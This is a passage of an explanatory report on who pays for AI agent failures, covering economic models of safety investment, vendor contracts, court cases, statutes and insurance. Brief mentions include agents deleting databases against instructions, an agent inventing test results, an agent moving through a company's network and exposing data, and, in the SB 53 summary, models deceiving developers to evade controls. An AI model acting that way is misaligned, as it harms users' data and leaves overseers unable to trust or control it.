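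In the main model, the provider pays no accident costs and gains from safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer product. But it has to spend the money before it bargains over the fee, and then it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 and would save ten firms $15,000 each. If bargaining gives the provider half of the savings, its fees rise by only $75,000, so it will not make the improvement. Together, the firms would be $50,000 better off if they split the full cost, but each negotiates alone.

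The provider underinvests in safety as long as the firms are still adding some of their own. Some of the harm is duplication, since ten companies might each pay for work that the provider could have done once. When the firms add nothing, the provider may invest either more or less than is best for industry profit, because competition between the firms also raises what they will pay for a safer model. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more if firms pay for a subscription than if they pay by usage, because usage fees discourage firms from using the model.

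Tsoy's results come from a theoretical model and use no data on what AI companies spend. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that access to AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others. The model leaves out catastrophic risk. Tsoy also assumes that the downstream firms bear the costs of accidents, but finds similar results in an extension that makes the provider liable.

Tsoy treats safety work as collecting training data, which makes a model gradually less likely to err. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but less suitable for an agent with access to a live database, where the best fix may be to remove that access.

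### What happens when nobody pays

Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the downstream firms something. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens if accidents cost these firms nothing. They argue that computing power is making agents' work very cheap, while checking it still takes human experts' time. In their model, checking also costs more when errors take longer to appear, so a firm can check a short piece of code cheaply but may find a long-term business plan too expensive to check.

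The firm sets its checking budget by weighing the cost of checking against the penalty for harmful unchecked work. That penalty depends on what Catalini and colleagues call the priced liability wedge, which covers everything that makes the firm pay for such failures, including court judgments, insurance premiums and damage to its reputation. As the wedge approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum feasible level. The firm then uses agents wherever they are cheaper than people, even where it can't tell whether the work is right.

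The same equation implies that firms check more when they use more agents and less when the agents become more reliable. Checking reliable agents less makes sense for each firm, but it means that part of the benefit of better agents will be lower spending on supervision rather than fewer failures. Catalini and colleagues add that checking also benefits other firms, through better tools and shared knowledge about safety. Since a firm gets only a little of this benefit from its own checking, it will check too little even if it bears a fair share of the losses from its own failures.

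The argument is sound within its assumptions, but the collapse is a limiting case that depends on a simplification. In the full formula for the firm's profit, checked work also brings in more revenue, but the equation that determines the checking budget omits this revenue. A firm that can sell reliable work for more than unreliable work would still do some checking even if no court or insurer charged it for failures. Similarly, a company bears the loss itself when its agent deletes its sales records. The risk of a collapse is greatest where the harm falls on outsiders or where customers cannot tell good work from bad.

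### Buyers who cannot observe safety

A vendor that spends more on preventing failures can lose sales if buyers can't tell how reliable each agent is. Suppose two vendors sell agents that process invoices. For every 1,000 invoices, the careful vendor's agent costs $12 to run and causes $1 of losses for the buyer, while the careless vendor's agent costs $10 and causes $5 of losses. If both sell at cost, a well-informed buyer will choose the careful vendor, because the total is $13 rather than $15. But a buyer who doesn't know about the difference in losses will compare only the prices, $12 and $10, and choose the careless vendor. The careful vendor then has to cut its safety work to stay in business.

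Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that in markets where AI agents trade with one another, thorough safety checks can put an agent at a disadvantage by making it slower and using more computing power. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but concede that it is not always possible to estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance. Buyers of ordinary software have long had similar difficulty judging risks before they buy.

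A guarantee could solve the problem without requiring buyers to understand the technology. If both vendors promised to pay for every loss, the careful one would have to charge $13 and the careless one $15, so buyers could choose the lower price. Catalini and colleagues expect agent vendors to compete this way, by selling guaranteed results, once failures cost real money. But a guarantee protects buyers only up to the amount the vendor can afford to pay.

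### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. Someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is the most they can lose. As a result, such people and firms take too little care and engage in risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

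A start-up that sells an agent can be in the same position. Suppose a failure would cost its customers $1,000,000, and k units of effort reduce the chance of a failure to 1 in k. If the start-up has only $250,000, it will choose 50 units of effort instead of 100, just as it would if the law made it pay a quarter of the loss. Full legal liability doesn't change this, because the start-up can't pay more than it has.

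The problem can be less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less than proper care. Suppose the law sets proper care at 100 units, which cost $10,000, and the start-up has $360,000. Under strict liability it would choose 60 units, for a total expected cost of $12,000. Under negligence it would take proper care, because it could spend the $10,000 and owe nothing for any harm. A start-up with only $160,000 would ignore the standard, because taking 40 units of care and risking bankruptcy has an expected cost of $8,000. Negligence also has this advantage only if a court can determine what proper care for an agent would have been, which may be difficult with such a new technology.

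*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that companies selling AI legal services are often young and have limited funds, so a serious mistake could cost more than the company owns. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service. The same problem can arise with larger companies, which can leave risky work to a small supplier or subsidiary that has few assets.

One possible remedy, proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, is for agents to deposit a bond before they take on tasks with serious consequences. If an independent overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or into an insurance pool. Shavell (2005) analyses a related rule requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets before they can engage in a risky activity. Both would give small firms more to lose, but they could also keep out careful start-ups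 that cannot raise the money.

### Managers who learn only from past losses

These models all assume the firm knows its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb admit there is no simple way to find the probabilities their model requires, which leaves many managers to rely on their own past losses.

Firms can judge how much to spend on preventing failures that are frequent and easy to see. A shop that makes 100 double refunds a month can estimate their annual cost quite well. Firms judge badly when failures are rare. Suppose every firm has a 10% chance each year of losing an important database. After five years, about 59% of the firms will not have lost one, and their managers may conclude that the risk is negligible.

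In the L/k model, a manager who underestimates the loss has the same effect on safety as a law that makes someone else pay it. If L is $1,000,000 but the manager believes it is $250,000, the firm puts in 50 units of effort and total costs rise to $25,000. A manager who has just been through a disaster may make the opposite mistake. If the manager believes L is $4,000,000, the firm puts in 200 units of effort. Total costs again come to $25,000, but $20,000 of this is prevention and only $5,000 is losses, so customers are safer than when the manager underestimates L.

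In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that errors of this kind are likely in the AI industry, which is young and has many venture-backed start-ups. Managers may be overconfident or judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example of it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and has an interest in showing that firms misjudge their risks. But Trout also concludes that these biases are strongest for catastrophes, and that insurers have less to correct when the risks are small or the accidents involve a firm's own product, because market pressure then adds to the effect of liability. This supports the optimistic prediction for many everyday agent failures. It gives less support for a rare deletion that bankrupts a customer, or for fabricated records that no one has found yet, because neither will appear in the past losses that a manager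 uses to set the budget.

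## Who pays: contracts, courts and statutes

How much a firm spends on preventing failures depends on its share of the losses. For most businesses that use agents, a standard contract sets that share before anything goes wrong. Courts and statutes matter more to people who have no contract with the company that built the agent, such as a customer whose data the agent exposes.

### What customers agree to

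Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that build on its Claude models. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate or error-free. The customer has to decide whether a person should review the output, and is responsible for all activity under its account. Neither side can claim compensation from the other for lost profits, revenue or data, even if the loss was foreseeable and resulted from negligence.

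The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers goes a little further, promising that the service will broadly match its documentation. It also excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, shows that this exclusion was still in place in August 2026.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make the customer responsible for what an agent does. The customer chooses the agent's access and instructions and must supervise it in proportion to the possible consequences. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the customer must raise the error with the bank or payment provider.

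As of September 2026, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* for the coding tool Cursor address the failures that appear most often in the incident records. Users who let the tool run code without confirmation assume all the risks, including outages and data loss, and are solely responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Companies that have negotiated a master agreement with Anysphere follow that agreement instead.

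The contracts also cap what the seller can owe. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) limit its liability to individuals who use Claude, and its *Service Specific Terms* set a separate limit for products it is still testing with business customers.

| Contract | Most the seller will usually pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | Fees from the past 12 months |
| Anthropic, test versions for business customers | Fees from the past 12 months or $1,000, whichever is less |
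| Anthropic, consumers | Fees from the past six months or $100, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, business customers (May 2025) | Fees from the past 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Anysphere, customers without a master agreement | Fees from the past six months or $100, whichever is more |

Suppose a company pays $2,000 a month for a coding agent that wipes a database worth $1,000,000. If the contract caps liability at 12 months of fees, the vendor owes at most $24,000, and it may owe nothing if the contract also rules out claims for lost data. In the L/k model, with effort again at $100 a unit, a vendor liable for the full $1,000,000 would choose 100 units of effort, while one liable for only $24,000 would choose about 15. The cap reduces effort in the same way as a lack of assets does, but rich vendors can use it too.

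This calculation leaves out the customers a vendor might lose after a failure. It also leaves out the deployer, which bears nearly all of the loss and so has a strong reason to keep backups and limit the agent's access.

Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. The same agent might draft emails for one customer and manage live databases for another, and the vendor often can't tell which. Gabison and Xian point out that providers can't quantify the resulting risks and so don't want to take them on. The two authors draw on the Coase theorem, which says that if the law is clear and bargaining costs little, the parties can agree to give each risk to whoever can manage it at the lowest cost.

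But most customers don't negotiate their contracts. Newman and Sawicki (2026) carried out the first large empirical study of these contracts, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. They found some surprisingly user-friendly clauses, but warn that terms users seldom read can shift legal risks and costs and even remove the right to sue.

Such terms are common. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined six generative AI services and found that all six made the user liable for outputs and accepted no liability themselves. According to Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), AI companies generally do not agree in their consumer terms to act as fiduciaries, which would oblige them to put the user's interests first. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors cap their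 own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors in general. Only 38% of the AI vendors cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of online software vendors.

AI contracts are only somewhat more one-sided than ordinary software contracts. The bigger difference is in what the product does. When the product is an agent, a disclaimer that would cover a spreadsheet's calculations covers the payments the agent makes. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that a customer may bear the whole cost of a mistaken supplier payment even if it configured the agent correctly.

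Some contracts go further and require an indemnity, which is a promise by the customer to cover the vendor's legal costs and damages when others bring claims against it. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Replit, which sells a coding agent, requires users to cover any loss it incurs from their use of the platform. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer covers claims by outsiders related to applications it has built with OpenAI's models, and the liability cap does not limit this promise. If the shoe shop builds its refund agent with OpenAI's models and a shopper sues OpenAI, the shop may have to pay for OpenAI's lawyers and the damages.

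Anthropic and OpenAI promise to cover business customers against claims that their models' output infringes intellectual property, and they exempt this promise from their liability caps. OpenAI withdraws the cover if the customer has disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A vendor could offer similar cover for databases deleted by its agent, on condition that the customer leaves confirmation prompts switched on. Customers would then have a reason to keep the prompts on, and the vendor would have a reason to make sure they work.

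Large customers are beginning to ask for such promises. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes sophisticated buyers who want performance warranties, rights to audit the vendor and liability tied to results. The firm thinks bargaining power is slowly shifting toward these buyers where AI performs critical tasks. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, warns in *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) that weak protections could stall adoption. It suggests that vendors run the agents themselves and sell the finished service instead of licensing the software. Both firms advise on such contracts and see mostly negotiated deals. A small business that clicks "I agree" benefits only if vendors extend the same terms, or the same fixes, to everyone.

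### Negligence and strict liability

Someone harmed by an agent can sometimes sue without relying on a contract. The usual rule in the United States is negligence, so the victim has to show that the developer or user failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm.

*How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes Judge Learned Hand's test, which courts use to decide what counts as reasonable care. Under this test, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the example with the $1,000,000 database, a court that applied the test perfectly would require 100 units of effort, the same amount a firm would choose if it bore the whole loss.

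Real courts have much less information. Herbosch notes that a victim may be unable to show whether a failure came from careless development or from the ordinary imperfections of a good system. Courts could borrow an approach from medical malpractice cases, where they sometimes award damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If there was a 40% chance that proper testing would have prevented a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $40,000.

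A victim doesn't always need to know what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could infer fault from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. An agent that deletes a live database after its user told it not to touch the data might be similar. Reconstructing the incident, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did with other agent failures, could also help, but the victim would need the vendor's or deployer's records.

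Strict liability would make developers liable for harm however careful they had been. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Calo expects negligence law to encourage better testing and controls anyway, as it has in computer security. But the norms for reasonable AI safety are still emerging, which makes it harder for a plaintiff to prove that a company fell short of them.

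Product liability law offers a partial exception, because it imposes strict liability for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor in one car. Herbosch explains that courts usually treat errors from an AI system's training as design defects instead, and then ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing defect, so that developers would pay for the resulting harm without proof of fault. But Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have typically classified standalone software as a service, which puts it outside product liability altogether.

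Under the economic loss rule, American courts generally leave purely financial losses between contracting parties to contract law. A company that loses only money because of an AI agent may therefore have only a contract claim, which the contract itself caps.

### What courts have decided so far

The best-known ruling concerns a deployer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after travelling, so Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied later. The airline refused because its actual policy required passengers to apply before the trip.

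Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

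*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply easily to agents. If a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer, it will struggle to deny responsibility when its agent refuses a refund. The ruling leaves open whether the airline could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, which would depend on their contract.

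A deployer could also face two claims that American law applies to employers, which Gabison and Xian discuss. Negligent selection means hiring a worker without reasonable checks, and negligent supervision means failing to monitor or control one. Under a third rule, vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm its worker causes on the job, even if it chose and supervised the worker carefully. Courts developed these rules for human workers, and it is still uncertain how they will apply to software. If the shoe shop never tested its refund agent or looked at its logs, either of the first two claims might succeed.

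Plaintiffs have also begun to sue vendors. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant accused Workday, which sells hiring software, of screening out applicants because of age, race and disability. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury in 2025 found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash that involved its Autopilot system. Haykel describes this as the first such verdict against a maker of automated vehicles in the United States.

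These cases concern discrimination and death rather than lost business data. So do most of the current suits Axios lists, which include a dozen against OpenAI over wrongful death, mental distress and similar harms, and others against health insurers that allegedly used AI to deny care. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, but that dispute is about whether the agent had permission to access them, not whether it made a mistake in a task.

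Court rulings on ordinary commercial failures may remain rare because of vendors' contracts. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms both require binding arbitration for disputes, and Anthropic's also bar customers from joining a class action. Arbitration is usually private and sets no precedent, so a vendor can lose to one customer without other customers learning about the defect or courts settling what reasonable care requires.

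### The European directive and American state laws

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. Manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. Axios expects the directive to make it easier for people harmed by defective commercial AI software to get compensation.

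The directive will do little for businesses, however, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can seek compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. A purely financial loss is not by itself grounds for a claim.

Under the directive, a family may have a claim if a defective agent destroys its photographs, but the shoe shop has none if it loses its sales records, and neither does a self-employed designer who loses a client's files. The directive also does not cover a shopper who receives the wrong refund, because the shopper has lost only money. Most of the deletions, outages and unexpected bills in the incident records would therefore fall outside it.

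Consumers' ability to sue could still benefit businesses. If a vendor adds a confirmation step to an agent because households can sue, companies that buy the same agent may get the safer version too. Vendors of agents designed only for businesses don't have this reason to add one.

The EU considered a broader law that would have made claims over AI easier to prove. As Herbosch explains, courts would have presumed a causal link once the victim showed fault and harm. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a business with a negligence claim has to rely on national law.

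California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A similar argument failed in *Moffatt*. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or say that someone else was partly at fault. The law also leaves liability caps in place, so a vendor can still rely on a contract clause in which the customer accepted the risk.

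State reporting laws cover very few commercial failures. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Such an incident has to fall into one of these groups:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
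- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that deletes one company's database causes far less harm than that. An agent that invents test results might deceive its user, but the law covers such deception only when it is linked to catastrophic risk. The duty also falls on model developers, not on the tool vendors and deployers that see most failures first. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours but also targets extreme harm from the most advanced models.

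These laws were written for disasters and may work well for them, but they will not give buyers and researchers the missing count of ordinary agent failures.

### Should the deployer or the developer pay?

Current contracts put most of the loss on deployers. Whether this reduces failures depends on what each party can do to prevent them. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) model this question formally in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*.

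In their model, a decision-maker such as a doctor or architect can choose a safe activity or a profitable one that may harm outsiders. An AI system recommends whether to go ahead with the profitable one. The system is reliable with probability p, in which case its recommendation is correct. Otherwise it is right half the time by luck, so the overall chance of a correct recommendation is (1 + p)/2. A system that is reliable 80% of the time therefore gives the right answer 90% of the time.

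The developer can spend money to raise p, but the user cannot see how much it has spent. The user can pay to check the system's work, but the check catches an unreliable result only some of the time. A user who causes harm also damages their own reputation, whoever pays the compensation.

If the user is liable, they have the right incentives to check the AI and to decide when to act on its advice. If the developer is liable, the user has an extra reason to adopt the AI, because they can shift the blame for errors. But developer liability can also discourage adoption, because a user who knows they will have little reason to check the AI may avoid it altogether for fear that an error will damage their reputation.

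But if only the user is liable, the developer gains nothing from making the system more accurate, because the user can't observe the developer's effort. De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability is better only when it leads users to check the system and those checks are critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to work without checks, the developer should be liable.

As a simpler example, suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of its tasks and each error costs an outsider $1,000, for an expected harm of $20 per task. The deployer can check each task for $5 and catch 60% of the errors. The developer can spend $4 per task on a better agent. If the deployer is liable, it checks the work but the developer doesn't improve the agent, and the reverse happens if the developer is liable.

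| Who is liable | Total cost per task if the better agent errs 0.5% of the time | Total cost per task if the better agent errs 1.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | $13 | $13 |
| Developer | $9 | $19 |

Developer liability is better, counting both the harm and the cost of preventing it, when the developer can remove most of the errors. It is worse when the developer can reduce errors only slightly and the deployer's checks would have caught more.

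A court could combine the two by making the developer liable only if the deployer had checked the work properly. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leaves even fewer situations in which the deployer alone should be liable. But the court would need evidence of the checks, and a deployer might respond by adding an approval step that produces good records but catches few errors.

In the model, better technology can also make things worse for a while if it leads users to stop checking too early, and developers may put less effort into accuracy if users become better at checking. Both results are theoretical, and the model deals with a person who considers one recommendation at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks.

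That difference strengthens the case for developer liability where errors come from the model or the product. Deployers can't retrain a model, and few can check every action an agent takes. Herbosch considers developers generally the best placed to reduce such risks, but would hold users responsible for risks they understand. For example, a deployer that gives an agent full access to its only copy of a database can prevent a disaster more easily than the model provider can. Replit's documentation already divides responsibility for security along these lines, making Replit responsible for the agent's guardrails and customers responsible for keeping untrusted content away from the agent and checking its output. But a vendor that promises guardrails may still owe very little for the losses if they fail.

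Voluntary promises can also lead vendors to invest in prevention. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's offer to protect paying customers from copyright claims gave the company a reason to avoid infringement. This supports extending such cover to agents' actions. A vendor would offer it only if it expected the extra sales to be worth more than the claims, which is most likely for failures it knows how to prevent.

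### How legal risk can limit learning

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent failures, but it can also discourage them from writing down what went wrong. American law lets companies withhold some communications with lawyers, and some documents prepared for litigation, from their opponents, so after a data breach they often have a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators.

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements. Some lawyers also restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company's staff, or limit who inside the company can read the findings. Lawyers are cautious because a court can order a company to hand over the findings. In 2020 a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an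 outside firm's report on its data breach, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz, 2023), a related study that drew on 69 expert interviews, found that insurers often appoint the lawyers, who may slow the response with extra legal steps and advise investigators not to write a formal report. The company might still fix the immediate problem, but engineers who join later won't know why the fix exists, and other companies can't learn from the mistake.

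Neither study measured how many later breaches this secrecy caused, and neither concerned AI agents. The pattern will probably carry over to agent failures that expose customers' data or injure outsiders, since these create the same fear of lawsuits and may involve the same lawyers and insurers. Secrecy could be worse with agents because the evidence includes the agent's instructions, its activity log and sometimes its written reasoning, and a log in which the agent acknowledges a rule before breaking it would help a plaintiff. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

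The pattern is less likely to apply when an agent deletes only its deployer's own data. The deployer has little reason to hide the details and may publish them to warn others or pressure the vendor. A vendor with a low liability cap also has less to fear from a written account, although it still has a reputation to protect. When Amazon described an outage as user error, for instance, outsiders lacked the full records they needed to judge the explanation properly.

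Higher liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent failures, but also to keep their investigations of failures confidential. Requiring companies to keep activity logs and share technical findings with an independent investigator could reduce this conflict, especially if plaintiffs could not use the investigator's report in court. Aviation in the United States works partly this way. The law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in damages suits but lets the parties use the underlying facts.

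## What insurers cover, exclude and require

Contracts and court rulings determine who bears the cost of an agent's failure, and insurance can then shift that cost to an insurer. First-party cover pays for a company's own losses, such as the cost of restoring a deleted database. Liability cover pays claims that others bring against the company. Either kind could make agents safer or less safe, depending on what the insurer knows about its client.

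### How insurance changes a firm's effort

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else covers the loss. In the L/k model, the firm that bore its whole loss chose 100 units of effort and expected to lose $10,000 a year. If an insurer covers 90% of losses and charges all its clients the same premium, the firm acts as if L were $100,000 instead of $1,000,000. It chooses about 32 units of effort, and expected losses rise to about $32,000. The insurer has to charge about $28,000 to cover its share. Clients pay for the added losses through their premiums, but none of them can lower the common premium by taking more care.

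The problem disappears if the insurer can observe each firm's effort and set the premium to match. The firm then gets the full benefit of an extra unit of effort, through smaller losses and a lower premium, and goes back to 100 units. Insurance can even increase effort by a firm that could not pay for the harm itself. The start-up with $250,000 in assets chose only 50 units, but it would choose 100 if it had to buy full cover at a price that reflected its effort. Trout points out that such a firm will not buy this cover voluntarily, because it gains little from insuring against debts it could never pay. A law or a large customer would have to require it.

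Insurers can also make clients bear part of each loss, monitor what they do, refuse cover to firms without certain safeguards, or reject claims from clients that broke the policy's terms. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argue that premiums tied to safety standards would give AI developers a financial reason to meet them. Car insurance provides some evidence for this. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer still.

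An insurer also sees many more losses than any of its clients. If it has 1,000 clients and each has a 10% chance a year of losing an important database, it will see about 100 cases a year and can learn which precautions worked. American car insurers shared an interest in reducing crashes, so in 1959 they founded a research institute whose crash-test ratings have shaped car design for decades (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the think tank CSIS).

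### What the new exclusions remove

Many insurance policies do not mention AI, so they neither explicitly cover nor explicitly exclude AI losses. Lawyers call this "silent AI". The research institute RAND sorted insurers by whether they exclude AI losses, cover them or stay silent, and found that the silent group was the largest (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, estimates that silent policies account for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* adds that these risks are largely unpriced. A client with a silent policy may get paid, possibly after a dispute, but an insurer that has not priced a risk cannot charge careless clients more for it.

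In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. Verisk, its parent company, described them to Jergler (2026) for *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
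| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of the policy that covers a firm's products and completed work |

It is unclear how well these forms apply to agents. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent that writes and runs a command seems to fit this definition. But a senior British underwriter told Insurance Insider (*Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, 2026) that the American exclusions deal with chatbots and generative AI and do not effectively cover agents. ISO may share this concern, since Allen reports that it was drafting separate exclusions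 for agents by July 2026.

The three forms probably matter less for everyday agent failures than their publicity suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injuries and damage to physical property, and Allen notes that ISO had been removing digital losses from them since the 2000s. These policies may never have covered a vendor whose agent deletes a customer's records, or the shoe shop's double refunds.

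Exclusions in other policies could have more effect. The insurer W.R. Berkley has filed one for its specialty policies that bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a client accused an accounting firm of negligence and merely alleged that an AI agent had done the work, the insurer could refuse to pay.

### The dispute over how far exclusions have spread

Allen describes insurers withdrawing from AI coverage. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of such requests. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. That count could come from only about 50 insurers, if each record is one insurer's form in one state and each insurer filed in all 49.

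An insurer that files an exclusion gains the right to use it but may never do so. AIG filed one and said it had no current plans to apply it. As of June 2026, Insurance Insider's sources seldom saw the exclusions in use, partly because insurers competing hard for liability business did not want to offer less cover than their rivals. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that wider use would probably follow the filings.

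Neither side knows what share of policies sold contain an AI exclusion, which would settle the matter. RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted ISO's forms. The evidence so far suggests that permission to exclude AI has spread rapidly, but it is much less clear how many companies have lost cover.

### Why agent failures fit cyber policies badly

Cyber insurance seems better suited to covering agent failures, since it pays for lost data and interrupted business. Insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies in August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). They were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, said its cyber policies still cover losses if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

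Most cyber policies are written for conventional security events, such as a hacker breaking into a server or an employee stealing data, but an agent can do a lot of damage without one. Claims Journal gives the example of a company that lets an agent into its network to fix weaknesses. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. There is no attacker, and the company gave the agent its access. Some insurers may also decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. Allen notes that if a policy defines a "user" as only an employee or contractor, it may not cover what an agent does.

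Cyber insurance is therefore least certain to cover failures without an attacker, which companies suffer most often. Other policies may not cover these failures either, since *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) finds that agents' risks do not fit neatly into professional, product or directors' liability insurance.

Specialist insurers offer policies written for AI. Munich Re's aiSure pays if a system misses a target, such as an error rate, that the insurer and client agreed on. Armilla covers underperformance and false outputs up to $25 million per client, and AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million. AXA XL sells an AI addition to its cyber policy, but only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so the shoe shop could not use it for an agent built on another company's model.

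In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that some insurers focus on model performance and others on copyright or deepfakes. Because the comparison relies largely on insurers' public statements, they treat it as an upper bound on the cover available. An insurer may advertise cover for "hallucination" while the contract limits which hallucinations count.

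### Why the risk is hard to price

Insurers normally set prices from years of claims, which hardly exist for agents. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, and that insurers often did not know whether a client used AI. The few known losses vary enormously. Allen's examples of losses from false or misused AI content range from the C$812 that Air Canada paid to the $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup with a deepfake.

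Insurers also face the risk that clients who use the same model will all suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $1 million, and will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all 1,000 clients use the same model, which has a 1% chance a year of a fault that harms every one of them. The average is still ten claims a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. It therefore has to keep far more money in reserve for the same average loss.

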